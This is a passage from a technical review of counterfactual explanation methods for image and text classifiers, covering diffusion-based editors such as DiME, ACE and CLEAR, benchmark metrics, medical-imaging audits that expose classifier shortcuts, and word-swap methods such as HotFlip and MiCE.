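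In the third operation, the diffusion model supplies a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next image, and DiME draws that image from a normal distribution with mean μ − Σ · ∇L and variance Σ. The loss is

L = λ_c · L_class + λ_p · L_perc + λ₁ · L₁

The class loss is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. The perceptual loss compares another trained network's representations of the new image and the original, so it mainly penalizes changes in structure and appearance. The L₁ loss sums the absolute differences between pixels. The perceptual and L₁ losses together play the role of the distance d(x, x′) in a tabular search. DiME first tries a class weight λ_c of 8. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries 10 and then 15, and it counts the image as a failure if none of these weights changes the prediction.

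To save memory, DiME approximates the gradient instead of running it backward through the entire inner denoising chain. It divides the gradient at the clean image by √ᾱ_t, as if the noisy image were the clean one with noise added in a single step. This makes the steering less exact but doesn't affect the validity check on the finished image.

The inner chains are also slow. Oueslati and colleagues put the total at around 1,800 denoising steps for one counterfactual.

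### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

A year later, the same three researchers started from adversarial attacks instead. ACE, the method that Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) describe in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, runs a standard attack on the pixels but passes each candidate through a diffusion model before the classifier receives it:

minimise L_class(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

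In ACE, the filter F adds a little noise to the image and then removes it. This also removes fine speckle, so the attack can alter the prediction only through changes that survive the filter. In effect, ACE makes the classifier robust without changing its weights.

The filter can also change details unrelated to the prediction, such as the hairstyle in a photograph when the aim was to add a smile. ACE therefore marks the regions that differ most from the original and restores everything outside them. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that the classifier doesn't guide this last stage, so the prediction could in principle flip back.

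Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, suppressed noise by using the gradient of a second, adversarially robust classifier to correct that of the classifier being explained. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) raises the serious objection that when the two gradients differ a lot, the edit mainly follows the robust classifier. The image may then look convincing but reveal little about the classifier being explained.

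### Faster estimates and masks

DiME's inner chain isn't strictly necessary. At any noise level, the diffusion model's prediction of the noise, ε̂, gives an immediate estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Weng and colleagues used this estimate in FastDiME and reported a 20-fold speed-up. FastDiME also uses a mask to mark the pixels where the estimate differs from the original, and it resets all the other pixels at each step.

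The shortcut has a cost in quality. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, replaced DiME's inner chain with the one-step estimate and changed nothing else. On a set of face photographs, the flip rate for smiles fell from 97.2% to 55.2%. Multiplying the gradient by eight raised it to 100% but left visible artifacts. MaskDiME keeps the stronger gradient and confines it with two masks, which it recomputes at every step:

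1. Measure how strongly the class loss depends on each pixel of the current clean image.
2. Build an outer mask from the pixels with the largest gradients, the top 5% for smiles. Inside it, take a guided denoising step. Outside it, insert the original image with the matching amount of noise.
3. Estimate the clean image from the result in one step.
4. Build an inner mask from the quarter or half of the outer mask's pixels with the largest gradients. Inside it, keep the new estimate. Outside it, restore the original pixels. The classifier receives this composite in the next round.

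The inner mask solves a problem Guo and colleagues noticed with a single mask. As the image approaches the target class, the class gradient weakens, and the terms that keep the image close to the original start to dominate. The inner mask counteracts this by restoring more of the original in the clean image. MaskDiME runs more than 30 times faster than DiME.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image at one fixed noise level instead of gradually lowering the noise. It revises the image up to 15 times, using a separate model that predicts the clean image directly. It stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 85%, which keeps the edits small. Over 99% of its successful edits finish within ten revisions.

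### CLEAR

In October 2026, largely the same group published *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method that addresses the conflict between editor and classifier. *CLEAR* works on a compressed code of the image, which takes less computation than working on pixels. Its editor is a flow-matching model, which predicts a velocity v for any noisy code, the direction in which the code should move to become a realistic image. *CLEAR* starts from a mixture of 60% original code and 40% noise and reaches a clean image in 20 steps.

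At each step, the classifier contributes a push u, which points toward a lower class loss. The push can partly oppose the flow, because the change that would raise the target probability fastest need not lead to a realistic image. CLEAR splits the push into a part parallel to the flow and a part at right angles to it:

u∥ = (u · v / |v|²) v

u⊥ = u − u∥

If the parallel part points the same way as the flow, CLEAR uses the whole push. If it points the opposite way, CLEAR shrinks it:

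û = u⊥ + (1 − β) u∥

where β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose the push has a length of 4 and its opposing part a length of 1. The cosine is then −0.25 and β is 0.5, so CLEAR halves the opposing part and leaves the rest alone. Once the opposing part reaches half the length of the push, CLEAR removes it completely. It also caps the adjusted push so that it never exceeds the flow itself.

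Zeng and colleagues compared CLEAR with two simpler rules on smile classification. Keeping the opposing component in full changed 99.7% of predictions, against 99.6% for CLEAR, but altered more unrelated facial attributes, 2.16 on average against 1.30. Removing the component entirely lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. CLEAR's correction is small in practice, since it kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing component across five tasks.

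CLEAR also uses a mask. It takes a saliency map for the target class, keeps the highest-scoring pixels (5% for smiles, 12% for age, 30% for animals), selects the largest connected region among them and enlarges it slightly. The classifier influences the image only inside this region. At the end, CLEAR copies the original pixels back everywhere else.

### Benchmark scores

Most comparisons use photographs of faces. CelebA contains about 200,000 of them with labels for 40 attributes, and CelebA-HQ offers sharper images. A standard task is to flip the prediction of a classifier that detects smiles. Zeng and colleagues give these results for CelebA-HQ, where DiVE is an older autoencoder-based method from 2021 and ACE-ℓ1 is the version of ACE that measures distance by absolute pixel differences:

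| Method | FID (lower is better) | sFID (lower is better) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 107.0 | not reported | not reported |
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 97.0% |
| ACE-ℓ1 | 3.21 | 20.2 | 95.0% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 99.4% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 99.6% |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, is the usual measure of realism. To compute it, one runs the original images and the counterfactuals through an image-recognition network called Inception and records its internal activations for each image. One then takes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the activations for each of the two sets:

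FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when both sets have the same mean and covariance. FID compares whole sets of images, so a low FID doesn't guarantee that any particular image looks real.

FID also favors counterfactual methods that change few pixels. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would score zero, the best possible score. Jeanneret and colleagues noted this bias when they presented ACE, and they proposed sFID to remedy it. They split the photographs in two, edit one half, compare the results with the other half, and average over ten random splits. The two halves contain different photographs, so unchanged pixels no longer have an exact match.

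Measured progress depends greatly on the metric. From DiME to CLEAR, FID improved by a factor of eight, but sFID improved only by a factor of 1.6. In an experiment in *CLEAR*, copying original pixels back into the edited image as a final step lowered FID by more than a third, from 3.52 to 2.18, without changing the flip rate. This copying is a legitimate way to keep an edit small, but it reveals nothing more about the classifier.

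FiRe, which came out two months before CLEAR and doesn't appear in *CLEAR*'s comparison, did better than CLEAR on this task, with an FID of 1.98, an sFID of 17.9 and a flip rate of 99.9%. At this level, the differences are too small to matter for understanding a classifier.

Flip rates depend heavily on tuning. DiME flipped only 41% of the smile predictions on CelebA-HQ with its default settings, but 97% after Jeanneret and colleagues strengthened its class loss. They reported only that ACE succeeded at least 95% of the time, so the 95.0% in the table may be a lower limit. Researchers usually compute FID only on the successful counterfactuals, so it doesn't reflect failures.

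The methods also differ much more on harder tasks. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they had to turn sorrel horses into zebras and vice versa. DiME changed none of the predictions, ACE-ℓ1 changed 47.0% and CLEAR changed 99.9%. Another method, RCSB, produced more realistic images than CLEAR (an FID of 8.0 against 24.3) but changed fewer predictions (94.7%).

For faces, researchers also measure closeness by checking whether a face-recognition network still identifies the same person and by counting how many other attributes change. The identity check is no longer informative, because ACE, MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR all reach 100% on smiles.

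### Comparing edits with what the classifier used

These scores measure realism, changed predictions or closeness to the original, but none measures faithfulness. That would require knowing which features the classifier used, and nobody has a record of those for an ordinary smile classifier. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual explanations generally lack this ground truth.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, planted a shortcut in a set of synthetic images. The label was the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background matched it in 98% of the training images. A classifier trained on these images was right only 51.1% of the time on test images where this link was broken, so it had evidently learned to rely on the background.

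Bender and Morik then trained a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first and counted the edits that changed both classifiers' predictions to the target class. A change to the background should work on both networks, but an edit that exploits a quirk in one network's weights should rarely work on the other. Both predictions changed for 6.0% of DiME's edits, 6.5% of FastDiME's, none of ACE's and 36.0% of those from SCE, an earlier method that Bender developed with other colleagues. In a second test, on a hair-color classifier trained on photographs in which hair color was correlated with gender, the figures were 20.0% for DiME, 12.0% for FastDiME, 26.5% for ACE and 92.0% for SCE.

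DiME, FastDiME and ACE change nearly all predictions on smiles but have low figures here. Edits that never changed the first classifier's prediction also count as failures, so the low figures don't show that all the failed edits were adversarial. SCE may also have an advantage because it uses an imitation of the classifier in its own search. Bender and Morik didn't test MaskDiME, FiRe or CLEAR, so it is unknown whether masks would help.

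Masks also limit in advance where an edit may appear, which can be misleading. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* fixes the editable regions before denoising begins. MaskDiME and CLEAR update theirs during denoising, but still choose them by saliency. Suppose a smile classifier responds to the mouth and, more weakly, to narrowed eyes. If the most salient 5% of pixels all lie around the mouth, the edit can change only the mouth, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the eyes don't matter. CLEAR would probably leave out the eyes even if they scored highly, because it keeps only the largest connected region.

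MaskDiME builds its masks from the same kind of gradient as the classifier's saliency map, so one would expect its edits to match the map whether or not saliency is a good guide to the classifier. Guo and colleagues nonetheless present the match as a strength. Zeng and colleagues are more careful about their own mask. They state that nothing changes outside it because their method copies those pixels, and that this doesn't show the mask is in the right place.

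Results on correlation difference, a measure Jeanneret and colleagues proposed when they introduced DiME, give some support to this worry. The measure is meant to show whether a method brings out features that a classifier may have learned to associate with the target. It is lower when the attributes in the edited images change together as they do in the data. On CelebA-HQ smiles, DiME, which has no mask, scored 1.82, compared with 2.28 for CLEAR, 2.58 for FiRe and 2.67 for MaskDiME. Guo and colleagues suggest that MaskDiME's local constraint may explain its weaker result. However, the measure relies on correlations in the photographs, and a classifier may not have learned all of them.

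People's expectations also influence the images through the choice of settings. Zeng and colleagues set the size of CLEAR's editable region separately for smiles, age and animals, and Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of MaskDiME's gradient by looking at the resulting images. This works for smiles because everyone knows what a smile looks like. It helps much less with Cohen and colleagues' example of a classifier that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient will die within five years, because nobody knows beforehand what the right edit would look like.

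## What counterfactual images have shown about medical image classifiers

Cohen and colleagues tested whether Latent Shift helps radiologists notice when a classifier is wrong. They showed two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, 240 chest X-rays in which a classifier had predicted one of six findings, such as a mass or an enlarged heart. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three gradient-based attribution maps and once with a short video in which the predicted finding faded, together with a heatmap of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

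The radiologists' confidence in correct predictions was slightly higher with the videos than with the maps, by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in the false positives was 0.04 points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in the false positives and saw a risk of overconfidence, although they add that some of the X-rays may have been mislabeled. The study had no condition without explanations, so it shows only how the videos compare with the maps.

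A short paper on the same experiment, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), reports that masses were among the findings that benefited most. Confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions of a mass and fell by 0.15 points for false ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs, for a mass, and the video exposed the mistake by shrinking the port. The experiment used only 20 correct and 20 false predictions per finding, so this result may not hold up in a larger study.

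One of the radiologists also came to believe that the classifier was detecting pneumothorax from the chest tube, a drain that doctors insert to treat it. This shortcut would be dangerous because the classifier could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The pneumothorax heatmaps are consistent with this belief, since they had almost no overlap with the areas that experts had outlined (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). But Cohen and colleagues point out that the outlines could be wrong, or that the classifier could be responding to another disease.

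### A test with laypeople

Mertes and colleagues measured understanding more directly, by asking people to guess their pneumonia classifier's predictions. They analyzed the answers of 118 people from an online platform, only eight of whom reported any experience in healthcare. Each person received one kind of explanation: GANterfactual images, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network to score each pixel. Participants saw 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had got wrong, and could move a slider to blend each X-ray into its explanation.

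The people with counterfactuals guessed more accurately than either of the other groups, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with their explanations, by about 0.7 standard deviations. They trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did. Since the LIME group guessed much worse, its trust may not have been justified.

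But the guessing task favored the counterfactuals. A counterfactual is meant to show the opposite class, so if moving the slider made the lungs cloudier, the classifier had probably predicted healthy lungs. Participants could work this out without learning what the classifier relied on, especially since they saw the right answer after each guess. They couldn't do the same with the attribution maps, which showed only the areas that had supported the prediction.

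Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier based its decisions on. The counterfactual group again did better, by 0.85 standard deviations against LRP and 0.66 against LIME. People with attribution maps often mentioned the spine, the abdomen or the armpits instead of cloudy lungs. This is better evidence of understanding, but it assumes that the classifier relied on cloudiness. Participants earned points for mentioning cloudiness because the training data defined pneumonia that way, and Mertes and colleagues had no independent evidence that the classifier used it. If the classifier had relied partly on something near the abdomen, participants who wrote "abdomen" would have been right but received no credit.

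### Retinal images that specialists took for real

Newer editors can produce medical images that experts struggle to tell from real ones. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a diffusion model to edit photographs of the retina. The edits added or removed signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then viewed photographs in sets of three, for up to 20 seconds, and tried to pick out the generated one. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the images generated by an older method that didn't use a diffusion model. On OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, experts could still identify the diffusion model's images more often than chance.

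In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals, where the right answer was the class the counterfactual was meant to show. The small gap suggests that the edits added recognizable disease or removed it convincingly. But Ilanchezian and colleagues had picked only counterfactuals that more than five people in the earlier test had taken for real, and 200 judgments are too few to rule out a sizable difference.

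These tests also don't show which classifier the images explain. Ilanchezian and colleagues used the method of Augustin and colleagues, which adds an adversarially robust classifier to the ordinary one. When they used the ordinary classifier alone, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. The convincing lesions therefore depend heavily on the robust classifier, which was less accurate (74% versus 81% when healthy and diseased eyes count equally). This doesn't matter for training doctors or educating patients, the uses that Ilanchezian and colleagues propose, but it makes the images weak evidence of what the ordinary classifier relied on.

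### An audit of five melanoma classifiers

The most thorough attempt to learn what medical classifiers rely on comes from dermatology. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes such as moles. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were ModelDerm 2018, DeepDerm (a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier) and a scaled-down copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023, so all five classifiers are now at least three years old.

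DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate GAN-based editor for each classifier on each of two image collections. Each editor turned a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, instead of with the original, cancels out any change the editor makes to every image.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed how the editor is trained. In the method they started from, the discriminator compared each edited image with real images that had received the target prediction. As in GANterfactual, this can reward changes that the classifier ignores. Their discriminator compares each edited image with real images whatever their prediction, so it rewards only realism, and the training signal for changing the prediction comes from the classifier.

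Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs made from 192 photographs for all five classifiers, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was "malignant". For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they could see. After each had done 100 pairs, the team turned these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions.

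Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it nearly always made a malignant prediction more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), because it had not been trained on such images. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns and the number of colors in a lesion, which dermatologists also use.

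The skin around the lesion also affected predictions. Hair usually pushed them toward benign in the magnified images. Pinker skin influenced most of the classifiers, but in different directions. The dermatologists noted it in 42% of the magnified pairs for the competition classifier. Darker surrounding skin went with malignant predictions, most prominently for that classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The edits couldn't show whether skin tone or lighting was responsible. Either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

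DeGrave and colleagues then tested the finding about pinkness without an editor. They shifted the colors of 20,260 images by a fixed formula and recorded how each classifier's output changed. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is strong evidence because a simple color shift has few side effects. They had no comparable way to add or remove only hair or only a pigment pattern, so the findings about those features still depend on the editors.

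How often an attribute appears in the pairs is only a rough guide to how much it affects the classifier's predictions. That frequency also depends on how many photographs the attribute could apply to, which changes the editor can easily produce and what the dermatologists can see. The dermatologists could miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues also excluded pairs with visible artifacts and pairs whose two versions didn't receive opposite predictions.

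Saliency maps would probably have missed most of these attributes. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, explains in the University of Washington news article *More than skin deep* (2024) that such maps show which regions of an image matter, but in dermatology the relevant textures and tones often overlap. A map that highlights the whole lesion can't show whether the classifier relied on the lesion's darkness or its number of colors.

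The counterfactuals also helped explain individual errors. Scanoma flagged one harmless lesion because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It flagged another partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a reason that is much harder to defend.

### RoentMod and the editor's side effects

Chest X-ray classifiers usually estimate the probability of many findings at once, and they can learn to use one finding as a shortcut for predicting another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, looked for such shortcuts by adding a single finding to normal X-rays and recording how the predictions for all the others changed. Their editor, also called RoentMod, is a diffusion model that follows a written prompt such as "left upper lobe mass". The edits are preset, and the classifier plays no part in producing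 them, so they are not optimized to change its prediction.

Two readers each checked 400 edited X-rays without seeing the prompts. The 800 images came from 100 normal X-rays, each edited eight times, once for each finding. About 93% counted as realistic, meaning only that the reader hadn't written a note saying otherwise. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the results too favorable. For six of the eight findings, 89% to 99% of the images showed the requested finding. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules.

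They then tested four classifiers. Because the classifiers' probabilities weren't directly comparable, they converted each prediction into a percentile among that classifier's predictions for the whole dataset and reported the median change. In all four, adding one finding to the X-rays changed the predictions for the others. Ark+, a large model trained on several X-ray collections, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Google's ElixrB raised its predictions for pneumonia and for edema (fluid in the lungs) by 58 to 75 points when other findings were added.

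Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use unrelated disease as a shortcut. However, RoentMod often added more than the prompt requested. The readers found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show edema, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But they also found one in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings, including hernias and lung masses. If the prediction for an enlarged heart rises after RoentMod adds a mass, the classifier may have detected an enlarged heart that RoentMod also added. A language model that rewrites a clinical note can cause the same problem.

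To allow for this, Cooke and colleagues compared the classifiers' predicted probabilities with how often the readers had seen each pair of findings together. If the readers saw an enlarged heart in 40% of the images with an added mass, a typical predicted probability of around 40% for an enlarged heart would be unremarkable, while 80% would suggest a shortcut. This check is sensible but rough, because it compares a median probability with a frequency, and a classifier's probabilities may be too high or too low in general. Testing the classifiers only on images where the readers saw just the requested finding would have separated the two explanations more clearly.

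Visible side effects of the editing probably don't explain all of the changes in predictions. Apart from the edema images, at most half of the edited X-rays showed an enlarged heart. If Ark+ had responded only to those hearts, its median prediction for an enlarged heart should have changed little when RoentMod added a mass, yet it rose by at least 20 points. But RoentMod may also have enlarged hearts too slightly for the people reading the X-rays to notice, and Cooke and colleagues accept that changes invisible to people could have affected their results. So their tests suggest that shortcuts are likely but don't show how large they are.

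### Repairing shortcuts

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new classifier on 65,315 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 136,000 synthetic ones from RoentMod. For findings that the prompt hadn't requested, they used how often the readers had reported each finding as the label, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to ignore the enlarged hearts that RoentMod had added.

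A classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with a finding above a random one without it. On NIH images, the new classifier's AUC was 3 to 19 percentage points higher than that of an existing classifier trained only on real NIH images, with the largest gain for edema (from 0.77 to 0.96). On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it was 1 to 11 points higher for five findings and one point lower for masses. The new classifier also responded much less to unrelated findings.

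It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts. RoentMod's image generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the synthetic images also brought in information from a second hospital. Ark+, which was trained on far more real X-rays, remained better on every finding except hernias in the Spanish data. The new classifier also tended to underestimate a finding when another was present, because the prompts for the synthetic images had added only one finding at a time.

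A more targeted approach is to generate counterfactuals for the classifier that needs repair and have someone correct them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, call this counterfactual knowledge distillation. A "teacher", who may be a person, compares the original image with the counterfactual and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the counterfactual is added to the training data with the original label. For example, if changing only the staining on a slide of healthy tissue makes the classifier predict cancer, retraining on the edited slide teaches it that healthy tissue can have this staining too. The cycle of generating, checking and retraining then repeats.

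This procedure works because some valid counterfactuals are medically wrong. Edits that expose a shortcut depict the disease poorly, but they are useful as training examples.

Bender and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides in which they had made the hospital of origin a strong predictor of cancer. They averaged the accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the misleading feature), so a classifier that relies on the shortcut scores badly. The method raised this average from 55.3% to 78.7%. One competing method reached 81.3%, but it needed labels showing which images contained the misleading feature. On images of rat ovaries, where the size of a follicle had become a shortcut for its stage of development, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, the best result of any method tested. Before the repair, counterfactuals for these images changed the follicle's size; afterward,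 they changed the cells inside it, which define the stage.

In most of these tests, the teacher was another neural network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A hospital that had such data could train its classifier on them directly. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on synthetic images of squares, where the human also worked, though less well than the network. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's performance fell to chance, so the benefit came from the corrections, not the additional images.

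The choice of editor was just as important, because the teacher can correct a shortcut only if the editor finds it. With SCE, the editor Bender and colleagues normally use, the repair raised accuracy on the tissue slides by 23 points. With ACE it made no difference, and with DiME and FastDiME accuracy fell.

### Counterfactuals without an editor

In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues proposed doing without an editor altogether. They object that a generative model explains one opaque system with another, so nobody can tell which of the two is responsible for a given change. Their method starts from an image that the classifier labels healthy and has four steps:

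1. Find the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased.
2. Look up the pixels that explain that image's classification, which the method has worked out in advance by masking parts of the image and rerunning the classifier.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, centered where those pixels lie in the diseased one, and move the brightness values inside it step by step toward theirs.
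4. If the prediction doesn't change, try a larger rectangle, and give up once the image has changed too much.

A clinician can also choose where the rectangle goes, for instance to test whether a change in one part of the brain would be enough for a tumor diagnosis. The method involves no randomness, so the same image always gives the same result.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labeled negative. With a strict limit on how much the image could change, it flipped 85% of the predictions for brain scans and 67% for skin lesions, more than GANterfactual or a diffusion-based method. With a looser limit, both of those methods flipped more of the skin predictions, but only by altering the images substantially. GANterfactual's edited images also looked very similar to one another, whatever the original, which suggests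 its editor had learned one standard way to produce the target class.

Some outside influence remains even without the editor. The method takes brightness values from a diseased image but not their arrangement, so it can't reproduce a texture or a pigment pattern. The rectangle may also make the image unlike any real scan, and the classifier's response to such an image may reveal little about how it handles real patients' scans. Kelly and colleagues don't aim for realism, but they haven't yet tested whether clinicians find these images useful for an audit.

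## Searching for word changes that flip a text classifier

A search on an X-ray can darken a pixel by one grey level and check how the classifier's output changes. A search on the pneumonia patient's note can't adjust the word "confused" in the same way, because words can't be changed in small steps along a scale.

A text classifier splits a note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The gradient measures how the predicted risk would change if any of these numbers changed slightly. But a small step away from the embedding of a word such as "confused" almost always leads to numbers that belong to no token, so the step doesn't correspond to any edit of the note. Rounding to the nearest token doesn't help much, because after a short step the nearest token is still "confused", and a step long enough to reach another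 word goes well beyond the region where the gradient is reliable.

Another approach is to compress the whole sentence into a code and alter the code, as Latent Shift does with X-rays. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, tested such methods and found that a small change to the code can change most of the sentence. One method, cfGAN, turned "This is one of Polanski's best films" into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all".

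Researchers usually measure the size of an edit by counting the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other (the Levenshtein distance) and dividing by the length of the original. But the result doesn't track the change in meaning. Changing "She denies chest pain" to "She reports chest pain" replaces one word in four, a distance of 0.25, and reverses the meaning. Changing it to "No thoracic discomfort reported" replaces every word, a distance of 1, but keeps almost the same meaning. The measure also gives the same distance for a change in blood pressure from 84/50 to 85/50 as for a change from 84/50 to 118/70.

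### Estimating the effect of every swap

The most direct way to find a good swap is to try them all. For a note of 400 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that means running the classifier 12 million times to change one token. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated all of these effects from a single run of the classifier and a single gradient. In terms of embeddings, their estimate for one swap is

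estimated change in L = (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

Here e_a is the embedding of the current token, e_b is the embedding of its replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If L is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability, the best swap is the one with the most negative result. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method as an attack, so they looked for the swap that most increased the loss for the correct class.

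Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, "confused" was (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient at that position was (2, −1). Three possible replacements, again with invented numbers, would score as follows:

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "confused" | Estimated change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| tired | (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.5 |
| alert | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.9, 0.4) | −2.2 |
| parking | (−0.4, 0.5) | (−1.4, 0.3) | −3.1 |

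"Alert" scores better than "tired", as hoped, but "parking" scores best because the formula doesn't require the sentence to make sense. The scores are also linear estimates, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a word, so one has to run the classifier on the edited text to see whether the prediction changes. To change several tokens, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partly edited texts at each step and makes further edits to each.

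Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly changed single characters. Replacing the "d" in "mood" with a capital P changed a classifier's label for a news item about Soweto from "World" (57%) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). For whole words, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, since changing "good" to "bad" should change a sentiment classifier's prediction. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the prediction for only 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had got right. An explanation, by contrast, should be able to show changes such as "good" to "bad".

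CLOSS, a 2021 method that McAleese and Keane describe, deals with the "parking" problem by considering only replacements that fit the sentence. It gets these from a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, and then uses gradients to rank them.

### How MiCE rewrites phrases

Swapping single tokens is a clumsy way to change a phrase. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, used a language model called T5 as an editor that can replace several words at once. They first train the editor on texts from the classifier's own task:

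1. For each text, compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to every token's embedding, and add up the absolute values to get one importance score per token.
2. Hide the highest-scoring tokens, between 20% and 55% of the text, and leave a placeholder in each gap.
3. Write the text's class in front of it and train T5 to restore the hidden words.

The editor thereby learns which words go with which class. To explain a prediction, MiCE gives it the wrong class on purpose:

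1. Hide the tokens with the largest gradients and write the target class in front of the text.
2. Sample 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on each result.
4. Adjust the share of hidden tokens by binary search. If hiding 27.5% produces a flip, try about 14%, and if it doesn't, try about 41%.
5. If nothing has flipped the prediction after four such levels, keep the three texts with the highest target probability and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

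Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. MiCE flipped every prediction on 5,000 film reviews, changing 17% of the words on average. It flipped 99.2% of predictions on newsgroup posts, changing 26% of the words, and 91.5% on multiple-choice reading questions, changing 33%.

The flip rate is a poor measure of how well the editor works, though. When Ross and colleagues removed the class label from both stages, leaving the editor without any indication of which class to write, MiCE still flipped 99.4% of the film reviews, but it had to change 37% of the words. MiCE tries dozens of edits per round, so at least one nearly always crosses the decision boundary. The training and the labels helped mainly by making the edits smaller.

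People had written their own edits for 76 of the film reviews, and these also flipped the classifier's prediction. Their edits were about as small as MiCE's, changing 15% of the words compared with MiCE's 18%, but on average MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. This could mean that the reviews had several equally good counterfactuals, or that the classifier relied on different words from the ones people noticed, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

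One edit suggested that the classifier used numerical ratings as a shortcut. Changing a rating of 7/10 to 4/10 made it call a review negative, although the rest of the text was full of praise. Ross and colleagues then looked at the 902 edits that had changed at most 5% of a review and counted which words MiCE removed or inserted unusually often. Numerical ratings were prominent among these words. MiCE tended to replace high ratings with low ones when the target was "negative", and low ratings with high ones when it was "positive". Because these edits changed so little else, they are good evidence that the ratings affected predictions. Ross and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have ignored everything but the rating, but the edits don't show how often it did. Applying a preset edit that changed only the rating to every review containing one would show how often the rating alone determined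 the prediction.

MiCE doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit. Ross and colleagues note that part of an edit might have been enough to flip the prediction, but that checking for this would further slow the search, which already took around 15 seconds for a film review of about 230 tokens.

### Editing without the classifier

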